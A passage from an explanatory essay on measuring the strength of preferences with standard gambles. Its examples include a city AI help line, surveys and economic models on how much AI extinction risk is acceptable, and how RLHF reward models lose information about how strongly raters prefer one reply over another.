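| Corrected | B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Raw, with closure added | M | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Raw, with closure added | B | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 2.70 |

B wins a vote by two to one. M wins narrowly when the raw answers are added up, because Cleo loses more from B than Ana and Ben together gain from it. If the city accepts the analyst's correction for probability weighting and loss aversion, B wins again, because the correction lowers what M is worth to Ana and Ben.

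The last two rows show a more troubling effect of adding a fourth outcome, V, in which the city closes the help line altogether. Ana and Ben find V exactly as bad as W, so their numbers stay the same. Cleo finds V much worse than W. With V at 0 and M at 1, W is at 0.67 on her scale, and B, which is still a tenth of the way from W to M, is at 0.70. Her loss from having B instead of M falls from 0.90 to 0.30, so she has a third of the influence she had on the choice between them. B now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about B or M.

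A contractor who wanted to sell B to the city could exploit this by insisting that the survey include closure. The city should fix the list of outcomes before it sees any answers, and then check whether leaving out any one outcome would change the winner.

The method has democratic appeal because it gives everyone a scale of the same length, much as an election gives everyone one vote. Mongin and Pivato report that several theorists have derived rules of this kind, known as relative utilitarianism, from axioms. But if Ana rarely calls the line and Ben depends on it for his housing, giving them scales of the same length doesn't show them equal concern.

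### Shared outcomes, explicit weights and separate groups

A city can instead tie the scales together with an outcome that it judges equally important to everyone. Suppose it chooses a week without running water at home. Each caller compares W for certain with a gamble that gives their best arrangement with probability p, and otherwise gives W and a week without water. At the point of indifference,

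(gap from W to the best arrangement) / (loss from a week without water) = (1 − p) / p.

With invented answers, the totals might be:

| Caller | Indifference probability | Gap from W to best, in weeks without water | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.48 | 0.62 |

B now wins on the raw answers, because the help line matters most to Ben. Adding V would make no difference, since the shared outcome fixes the size of each unit. This comparison assumes that a week without water is equally bad for everyone, but it is probably much worse for someone with a newborn baby. Choices between gambles cannot test this assumption, for the same reason they could not test the original scales.

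In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a different common unit, the barely noticeable difference in happiness, which he also used to support Harsanyi. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, with this unit, a person who notices finer differences counts as gaining more from the same improvement. A city that used it would therefore favour its more sensitive residents.

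Stating the weights explicitly lets people challenge the comparison. The city might give more weight to callers who need the line often or have no other way to get help. It could also ask a panel how many callers like Ana would have to move from M to B to matter as much as one caller like Cleo making the same move. Health economists call this a person trade-off. The method assumes that benefits to different people can be added together, so its results can't be used to argue that they can.

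Often the city needs only a rough idea of the weights. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Cleo has a weight of c, the raw answers favour M when

0.90 × c > 0.20 + 0.60, which means that c is greater than 0.89.

With the corrected answers, M wins only if c is greater than 1.39. If the city concludes that the line matters at least 1.5 times as much to Cleo as to each of the others, M wins on both sets of answers, and the city doesn't need to settle the exact weight.

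The most cautious option is to report groups separately and give no total. The city would report that callers like Ana and Ben prefer B and callers like Cleo prefer M, along with the size of each difference on the group's own scale. This avoids comparisons between groups, although an average within a group still needs a common scale for its members. The council would still have to weigh the groups against one another, explicitly or not, when it chooses an arrangement.

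### A UK study of life satisfaction

We have to turn from AI to life satisfaction to find a real survey that went through the whole process, from gambles to a national total. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues recruited 300 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party support, and analysed the answers of 297 (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, 2025). The respondents read about five lives, from one with a job the person loves, close relationships and daily sport to one of illness, loneliness and unpaid bills. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

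The respondents then valued the lives in a chain of standard gambles that ended with death. Each gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. The chance then fell in steps, to as low as 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted the gamble. In one set of gambles, respondents made a medical decision for themselves. In another, they acted as policymakers and chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not how.

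In the gambles that didn't involve death, 79% of respondents were averse to risk for themselves and 87% were averse to inequality. Neither attitude was related to political views. Respondents who avoided risk tended to avoid inequality too, but 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. This fits poorly with Harsanyi's observer, who treats a spread of outcomes across people the same as a spread of chances for herself. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with others' lives because they are unsure what others want.

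To combine the answers, the researchers divided each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the current distribution of life satisfaction in the UK. They describe this as giving everyone equal "voting" power. They then worked out what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, whose average is 7.45:

| Gambles used | From the mean utility curve | From the median utility curve |
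|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Inequality | 6.53 | 5.69 |

All four figures are below the plain average of 7.45, so that average overstates how good the distribution is by the respondents' own standards. The mean curve reflects how strongly each person feels. The median curve gives the lowest equal level that half of the respondents would prefer to the actual distribution. For inequality, switching between the mean and median curves changes the result by 0.84 points, nearly as much as the gap between 7.45 and the mean-based figure.

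The size of the gaps also depends on how people weigh very small chances. When the researchers adjusted for typical probability weighting, the four figures were only 0.30 to 0.74 points below the average. With the most extreme weighting they tried, the largest gap was 0.36 points. They had to extrapolate because they found no study that measured how people weigh chances below 1 in 100.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the same weakness as scaling from 0 to 1, because the result depends on which outcomes are in the set and how common they are. If we apply it to the raw help-line answers and count each arrangement once, M comes out slightly ahead when closure is excluded, but including closure puts B well ahead.

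### Respondents who exaggerate

Suppose the three callers know that the city will scale their raw answers from 0 to 1 and add them up. Ana wants B to win, so she has a reason to understate how much she values M. If the others are honest, she can reverse the result by answering 0.69 instead of 0.80. Ben can do the same by answering 0.29 instead of 0.40. If all three exaggerate as much as they can, Ana and Ben put M at 0 and Cleo puts B at 0. The totals are then 2 for B and 1 for M, the same as in a simple vote.

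Scaling from 0 to 1 at least limits how much someone can gain by exaggerating. Scaling by the shared outcome would let Ben outweigh both of the others by claiming that the help line matters as much to him as ten weeks without water. A respondent can't inflate weights based on call records or disability by changing her answers. Cooper and colleagues warn of a similar problem with life satisfaction, since people who want to influence policy may misreport how satisfied they are.

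In a large survey, one dishonest answer barely affects the result, so most people have little reason to give one. A union or a company could still coach hundreds of respondents. Carrying out one of a caller's choices for a month encourages her to answer honestly only if she cares more about that month than about the city's decision. The city could measure the problem by telling a random half of the sample that their answers will help decide the arrangement. If that half gives more extreme answers than the other, the city should be wary of any close result.

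### Small groups with much at stake

Suppose a new AI system for a phone line would save most callers a few minutes. Of 1,000 callers, 950 would each gain 0.05 on a common scale. The other 50 have speech impairments that the system can't handle, and each would lose 0.80. The gains add up to 47.5 and the losses to 40, so the system produces a net gain of 7.5, or 0.0075 per caller. That average doesn't show that one caller in twenty would lose most of what the line is worth to them.

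A defender of adding can reply that the sum gives the 50 callers full weight, and that many small gains can matter more than a few large losses. But this assumes that the scale compares people correctly. If it runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, nobody can lose more than 1, even someone who would miss urgent medical help. The result would reverse if the 50 callers' losses counted just 1.19 times as much as the scale implies, and few cities could claim to compare people that precisely.

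Sen and Williams object that a sum discards all information about who gains and who loses. A city can keep that information by publishing each group's result next to the total, along with the number of callers who would lose heavily. It can also decide in advance that some losses are unacceptable, however much others would gain. Harsanyi himself wanted general rules to protect people's rights, with only rare exceptions, even where breaking a rule would do more good in a particular case. One such rule would guarantee that anyone the AI can't understand will reach a human.

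### Preferences about other people's lives

Some residents will have strong views about a service they never use. One may want AI to take over because he thinks people who call about benefits don't deserve a human. Another may want human staff for the sake of an elderly neighbour. Either could accept large risks to get the arrangement they want, so their answers to the gambles could show strong preferences.

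Sen and Williams doubt that the strength of a preference about someone else's conduct is a good guide to its moral importance. In their example, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His stronger preference is about her reading, which he has no right to control.

In his 1977 paper, Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. By 1992, Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives, presumably including kind ones.

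The wider exclusion prevents double counting, though it seems harsh. Suppose Ana's answer reflects concern for her mother, who also answers the survey. The sum then includes her mother's interests twice, but those of a caller with no family only once. But some people, such as young children and callers with severe dementia, can't answer for themselves. If the city drops everyone's concern for them, their interests may not count at all. The city should ask someone who knows them well to answer on their behalf, and count that answer as theirs.

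A city can also use people's views about others without adding them to the total. Harsanyi distinguished personal preferences from moral ones, which give everyone's interests the same weight, and the UK study used separate gambles to ask about both kinds of choice. The help-line survey could do the same. Ana would first say which risks she would take with her own service, and the city would add those answers to the total. She would then say, as if she were a policymaker, how much callers like her should give up to protect callers who can't use the AI. Her second answer could help the city choose the weights, but only if the city also asked the callers who need the protection.

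## Asking about AI futures that nobody has experienced

Ana, Ben and Cleo have used every arrangement on the invented help line, but nobody has experienced the outcomes at stake in the largest decisions about AI. In 2026 a public web page asked visitors to imagine a global vote on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the scenario, experts are confident that there are two possible results. The first, with a 90% chance, is a utopia where every disease has a cure, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. The second, with a 10% chance, is the death of every human on Earth.

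### What a yes or a no implies

This is a standard gamble with the present as the certain outcome and extinction (utility 0) and utopia (utility 1) as the anchors. Building superintelligence has an expected utility of 0.90, so someone who votes yes values the present at 0.90 or less, and someone who votes no values it at 0.90 or more. For a yes voter, the drop in utility from the present to extinction is at most 9 times the rise from the present to utopia.

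Four invented voters show how much such a bound leaves open:

| Voter | Utility of the present | Vote | Fall to extinction, relative to the rise to utopia | Largest extinction risk the voter would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 times | 80% |
| Ella | 0.89 | Yes | 8.1 times | 11% |
| Finn | 0.91 | No | 10.1 times | 9% |
| Grace | 0.9999 | No | 9,999 times | 0.01% |

Ella and Finn feel almost the same but vote on opposite sides. Finn and Grace vote the same way, although Grace would accept only a tiny fraction of the risk that Finn would.

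An interviewer could tell these voters apart by repeating the question with different extinction risks, such as 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%. A pollster with less time could give each respondent one risk, chosen at random. If 40% of people accepted a 5% risk and 30% accepted a 10% risk, about 10% would value the present at between 0.90 and 0.95. A search in late 2026 found no published survey that varies the extinction risk in either way.

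Researchers have more often asked people what they believe. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has one slider for how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and another for how large the impact on society would be, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Neither answer shows how much risk a person would accept for a given benefit. The second slider also has a maximum, so someone who has already rated a lesser disaster near it has little room to show how much worse extinction would be.

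### Why the answers are hard to trust

In the superintelligence vote, people may misjudge both anchors. Suppose the present is really worth 0.80 to a voter, so she should vote yes. If she can imagine only a quarter of the improvement utopia would bring her, she treats utopia as worth 0.85 and the gamble as worth 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77. She therefore votes no, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the present is worth at least 0.90 to her. She can't check her picture of utopia against anyone's experience, and more facts may not help if living for centuries would be transformative in Paul's sense. Extinction is also hard to judge, because nobody could ever report what it was like.

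The certain option is vague too. The web page leaves open whether a no vote would rule out superintelligence for good or only until the next vote, and what would happen to existing AI.

Many people will refuse a 10% risk of extinction, so the interviewer will have to offer much smaller risks. Grace would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who would accept only 1 in a million gives the loss from extinction about 100 times as much weight as Grace does, relative to the gain from utopia. But both risks may just sound tiny to a respondent, and corrections for probability weighting are least reliable for very small probabilities.

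Some respondents will refuse the gamble at any odds. If they mean it, they reject the continuity axiom, and the present has no utility on this scale. To check, the interviewer can point out that a world without superintelligence also has some risk of extinction, for example from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and then offer a choice between two such worlds. In the first, life stays much as it is now, with a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction this century. In the second, everyone has a far poorer life, but the chance is 1 in 1,000. A respondent who prefers the first trades extinction risk against other things, so her earlier refusal may have been a protest against the question or against AI. If she always takes the lower risk, however poor the life, she is consistent, and the analyst should report her refusal as it stands instead of turning it into a utility just below 1.

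Some respondents may not believe a stated risk of 10%, since even experts disagree about the real risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median probability between 40% and 60% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so it doesn't represent the public, but the public is divided too. In a Public First poll for Politico, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none, according to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Express Tribune's *Majority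 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) similarly reports that about two thirds see at least a moderate risk.

Suppose one voter values the present at 0.70 but privately puts the risk at 50%. The gamble is then worth only 0.50 to her, so she votes no. Another voter values the present at 0.97 but votes yes because he thinks AI could never kill everyone. An analyst who assumed that both had accepted the stated 10% risk would wrongly conclude that she values the present above 0.90 and that he values it below 0.90.

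Respondents may also doubt the 10% because it comes from the people who want to build the system. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The interviewer should first ask for the respondent's own estimate of the risk, and after she votes, ask which risk she had in mind. If it was 50%, her no vote shows only that she values the present at 0.50 or more.

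**Private and moral preferences.** A voter may be thinking of her own life, of her children or of all future generations. Someone who is terminally ill might gain a great deal from utopia and have little of her own to lose, but still vote no for everyone else's sake. Three versions of the question could help separate these motives:

- She alone has a 90% chance of a very long, healthy and rich life, and a 10% chance of dying.
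- Everyone faces this gamble separately, so about one person in ten dies and the rest live in utopia.
- Everyone faces it together, so there is a 10% chance that nobody survives.

Her own chance of dying is 10% in each version. If she accepts the first and refuses the second, she is probably unwilling to impose the risk on others. If she refuses only the third, she cares about the survival of humanity beyond the number of deaths. Charles Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people have this instinct, although the second and third versions count equally in his own model.

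### Calculating an acceptable risk

Jones uses a model to estimate how much extinction risk from AI is acceptable without asking anyone about extinction. He assumes a curve for how utility rises with consumption, fits it to the value Americans place on reducing ordinary risks of death, and calculates the level of risk at which the gains from AI stop being worth the danger. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year.

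The result depends heavily on how sharply the curve bends, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. Above 1, utility approaches a ceiling however much consumption grows.

In Jones's simplest case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction each year. He made up the 1% as an illustration. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption. If c is consumption relative to today's, the value of a year of life is

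6 + log c with log utility, and 7c − 1 with a coefficient of 2.

With log utility, a year of life becomes worth 10 years of consumption after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold. Running the AI that long carries about a 1 in 3 risk of extinction, which is worth accepting under this curve. With a coefficient of 2, the value reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher, and the accepted risk is 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the limit falls to 5 years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that today, so the AI should not run at all under either curve.

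Jones also considers a single risk at the moment of deployment, which is closer to the question on the web page. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
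| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

These figures can be put on the same scale as answers to gambles. If extinction has a value of 0 and successful AI has a value of 1, a largest acceptable extinction risk of 4.9% gives the future without AI a value of 0.951.

With a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth alone doesn't justify a 10% risk, but wealth with a halved death rate does. This is because longer life directly offsets the danger of death, while extra consumption matters less as people get richer. The web page's utopia includes both wealth and long life, so two voters with the same curve could vote differently because one was thinking about money and the other about living longer. A survey should therefore offer the two benefits separately.

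Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They discount future utility by 3% a year and assume that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human flourishing, would cause immediate extinction. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% with log utility, 0.28% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 (their baseline), and about 1 in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2.

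That last figure is less than 1/4,000 of Jones's 4.9% for the same coefficient. Most of the gap seems to come from the consumption level at which life is no better than death in each model. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. In their baseline, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Jones's level, by contrast, is hard to accept because it is so high. With a coefficient of 2, life stops being worth living at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and many people in poorer countries live on less.

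Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their scenario grows so fast that the remaining eighth would overtake today's level in about seven years. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% immediate risk followed by a 1% risk fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner warn that their model uses one coefficient both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether the two are related.

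Calculation has the advantage of starting from choices people understand, about money and ordinary dangers. But it then extends a utility curve far beyond those choices, and the numbers above show how much the results depend on the curve's shape. Answers to gambles could test that shape. If someone accepts a 10% risk for wealth alone, her choice fits log utility much better than a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, provided that she believed the 10% and could imagine the wealth.

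### What opinion polls leave out

Most polls on AI count how many people agree with a statement. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Someone who wants a few more months of testing and someone who would give up every benefit of AI to stop it could both answer "too quickly". On a common scale, the 8% would outweigh the 64% if each person in the smaller group cared more than eight times as much as each person in the larger one. That may be unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the percentages.

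Quinnipiac's poll, published on 30 September, offered more choices. In it, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The question didn't specify how long the delay would be, so a respondent could agree while thinking of two weeks.

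The Politico poll came closer to a gamble. According to Sputnik, 43% of respondents found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if this made the systems safer, while 37% would accept risks to keep the lead. But the question doesn't specify how large the risks are or how far behind the country would fall. Two people with the same preferences could answer differently if one thinks disaster is almost certain and the other thinks it is impossible.

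Beliefs also complicate comparisons between groups. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Liberals probably became more concerned because they now think AI is more dangerous, not because they value human survival much more than they did a few years ago.

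Pollsters could learn more by asking about a specific trade-off, such as whether people would wait five years for the benefits of advanced AI if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If they gave randomly assigned groups different delays and risks, the results would show how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk.

### People who take risks in general

In *Support for AI Development*, Jason Jones (2026) surveyed 8,551 US adults between April 2024 and May 2026, recruiting 11 a day through Prolific. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", scored from −3 to 3, and their general willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). People five points apart on the risk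 question therefore differed by about 1 point in support. This difference is nearly twice the fall in average support over the survey, from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30.

This is a correlation in a sample that doesn't perfectly represent the country. People who like risk may value the benefits of AI more, expect fewer harms, or expect the same harms and mind the danger less. Only the first would mean that they prefer a future with AI more strongly than other people do.

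Men in the survey supported AI more than women did. Suppose, for illustration, that men also rated themselves one point more willing to take risks. About 0.2 of the gap in support might then reflect a general attitude to risk rather than a different view of AI. The same problem would affect gambles over extinction and utopia, where a group might accept larger risks just because it is bolder in general.

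Adjusting for people's general willingness to take risks might remove real differences in what they stand to gain or lose. In Charles Jones's model, poorer people accept larger risks because extra consumption matters more to them. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, but only 2.5 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If poorer people also describe themselves as willing to take risks, the adjustment would hide that they have more to gain.

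It would be better to give everyone a second gamble unrelated to AI, such as one about waiting times at a clinic. If one group takes more risks in both gambles, its general attitude to risk is a likely explanation. If it takes more risks only in the AI gamble, the researcher should look for differences in beliefs and how people value the outcomes.

### Setting a risk tolerance for AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI publish safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that each framework should start from a risk tolerance, which it defines as the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept. It cites aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. The paper argues that regulators should set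 the tolerance for AI through a democratic process, and that developers should meanwhile publish their own and consult the public.

Current frameworks are far from this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. (The two papers share authors, and the scores measure how closely companies follow the first paper's proposal.)

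Answers to gambles could help set a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose the median respondent would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction over ten years in return for some stated benefits. That limit would apply to the whole industry. If ten companies each released ten models in that time, an equal share would be about 1 in 100,000 per release. If each company instead allowed a 1 in 1,000 risk for every release, the total risk would reach almost 10%.

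The method is more reliable for smaller disasters. Campos and colleagues give the example of tolerating at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many people have lived through a long power cut, so a survey could ask them how much extra risk of another they would accept in exchange for a benefit they have also experienced.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue against letting AI companies set such limits at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which are acceptable. A survey commissioned by a developer doesn't answer this objection, because the developer would still write the description of utopia and choose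 whether the median respondent or the most cautious tenth should set the limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that technologists use speculative existential risks and talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards. Gambles over utopia could be abused in a similar way, because a sufficiently attractive promise can seem to justify almost any danger. With log utility and infinite consumption, Charles Jones's formula allows any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing. Starr, by contrast, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to the level people normally accept in routine living, about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. A 10% chance that everyone dies would expose each person to as much risk as about a thousand years at that limit, and it would also put all future generations at risk.

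Starr also thought that risk analysis had to consider public attitudes and values, so his view allows regulators to use people's choices between gambles as evidence. Ignoring the public wouldn't make the decision about AI deployment neutral. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make that decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to accept existential risk.

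Consent is a harder problem because people can't opt out of an extinction risk the way they can choose not to fly. If 60% of respondents accept a 1% risk of extinction, the other 40% have to face it too, along with children and everyone in countries that weren't surveyed. Gamble answers therefore seem better suited to tightening a risk limit than to loosening one. If most people refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk even for a generous version of utopia, a company that plans to run a larger one can't claim that society has accepted it. If most people accept the risk, the regulator still has to consider those who refused and check whether those who accepted believed the stated risk.

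## Using gamble answers in AI training, and AI models as stand-in respondents

Developers train chatbots on the choices of paid raters, who say which of two replies is better but not by how much.

### From choices to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every reply a number, to the raters' choices. It then adjusts the chatbot to earn a higher average reward without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r is the reward, then

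chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

If reply A wins 60% of comparisons with reply B, its reward is higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If it wins 99%, the gap is 4.6. Treating the gap as a difference in quality makes some sense for a single rater who makes more mistakes when two replies are close in quality. With many raters, a large gap may only mean that they agree that A is better.

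Suppose 100 raters compare two replies, A and B, to a question about housing benefit. An interviewer also asks them about gambles in which the worst outcome is no reply. The 60 raters who prefer A find B as good as a 95% chance of A. The 40 who prefer B find A only as good as a 30% chance of B.

| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
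| 40 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0 |

B has the higher average if the gap between no reply and the best reply counts equally for everyone. But if every rater picks her favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and training gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if the 60 had the strong preference and the 40 the mild one. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the raters' answers with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous.

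Careless raters can improve the result. Suppose each rater's choices follow the formula, replacing the difference in reward with β times the difference in her utility, so that a lower β means more careless choices. If β is 10, the 60 raters who prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while the 40 who prefer B almost always pick B. A then wins 37% of comparisons, and training favours B. If β is 100, nearly everyone picks her favourite and A wins 60% again.

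### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility a chatbot could give its users, divided by the average it gives them after training. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each rater makes one comparison, every training method has some population for which this ratio is at least about β/2. When β is 10, those users get at most about a fifth of the utility they could have had. For standard training, the worst-case ratio is at least about β when β is large. The rule that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour can make this ratio grow exponentially with β.

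These are worst cases, like the ratios for voting rules. They arise because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences, since each reply wins half the time either way. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the population's mix of preferences, so a developer might recover some of the lost information without asking raters how strong their preferences are.

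### What gambles over replies could add

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove what different kinds of answers reveal about a reward function. They consider sequences of actions, which for a chatbot could be whole conversations. If raters never make mistakes, comparisons between sequences reveal little more than their order. If mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly, unlimited comparisons also reveal how much better one sequence is than another. Choices between gambles over sequences reveal the relative sizes of these differences without relying on mistakes, and so determine the total reward of every possible sequence once a zero and a unit are chosen.

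This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to rewards. A developer could still divide the total reward among the steps in various ways, and the rewards for steps the system can never reach stay unknown. The proof also assumes unlimited data and raters who follow expected utility, which real raters often don't.

Training maximises an average reward, so it needs numbers that are meaningful when averaged over probabilities, and answers about gambles can provide them. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a language model is mathematically like a set of gambles, because it assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy the four axioms, there is a reward function whose average ranks the models in the same order as the developer does.

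In practice, a rater might compare two assistants without knowing which of two questions she will need to ask. One assistant fixes a spelling mistake in the answer to the first question, and the other fixes a dangerous medical error in the answer to the second. If she finds the assistants equally good when the spelling question has probability p, then

p × (value of fixing the spelling) = (1 − p) × (value of fixing the medical error).

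In Whitfill and Slocum's earlier example, these improvements were worth 0.2 and 100, which gives p = 0.998. Few raters could distinguish that from 0.99, which would make the medical error 99 times as important as the spelling error instead of 500 times. A developer would need to link the two errors through gambles that include an error of intermediate importance.

Gambles also can't measure a preference that a rater doesn't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference. A rater with no view about two replies could still name an indifference probability, and a figure with two decimal places would look more meaningful than a bare choice. Asking the same question on another day would help identify such answers.

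### Experiments with strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between gambles only as an idea for future work. Their experiments used stated willingness to pay. They collected over 25,000 judgements of how much the better of two replies was worth, and the raters reported that each comparison took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

In the most direct test, raters chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on willingness to pay picked the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where willingness to pay was right 92% of the time and plain choices 33%.

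Whitfill and Slocum also trained a chatbot on the real judgements. The table shows how often each version favoured the reply that people preferred:

| Comparisons counted | Plain choices | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The chatbot trained on willingness to pay did worse on style but better on the replies that raters cared about most, which is the purpose of the method. The gains were modest, and the raters never actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's figures by their standard deviation to make them comparable, so that raters whose answers varied more would not get more weight just for that reason. As with the UK study of life satisfaction, they chose how to weight people against each other rather than measuring it.

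Other researchers have looked for signals of preference strength that are easier to collect. Chittepu and Singhal (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use labels that say which of two preferences is stronger. These labels resemble Harsanyi's comparison of differences, but without the gamble. They came from existing scores and a language model, so the results don't show how well human raters would do. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength from relative signals such as response times, which need no extra work from raters. It recovered strength better than methods that used choices alone, but it leaves finding easy-to-collect sources of such signals to future work.

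### Lotteries that make the decision

Some papers on AI training discuss "maximal lotteries". A maximal lottery takes people's choices as given and uses chance to pick the result, so it is not a way of questioning people.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so standard training favours red, even though three of the five people rank blue first. The maximal lottery chooses blue with certainty, because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. It mixes options only when no option beats all the others by majority vote. For example, if majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red, all by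 the same margin, each colour gets a one-in-three chance.

The rule uses only the size of each majority, so it doesn't recover strength of preference. In the housing benefit example, it would choose A with certainty if all the raters picked their favourites. Its advantage is a better guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that a training method based on the rule keeps the worst-case loss to about β/2, and no method can do better with one comparison per rater.

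### Whether models' own choices fit expected utility

A developer or a city might ask an AI model to answer as a person would, to avoid the cost of interviews. The model's choices between gambles may not resemble any person's, even if they are consistent with each other.

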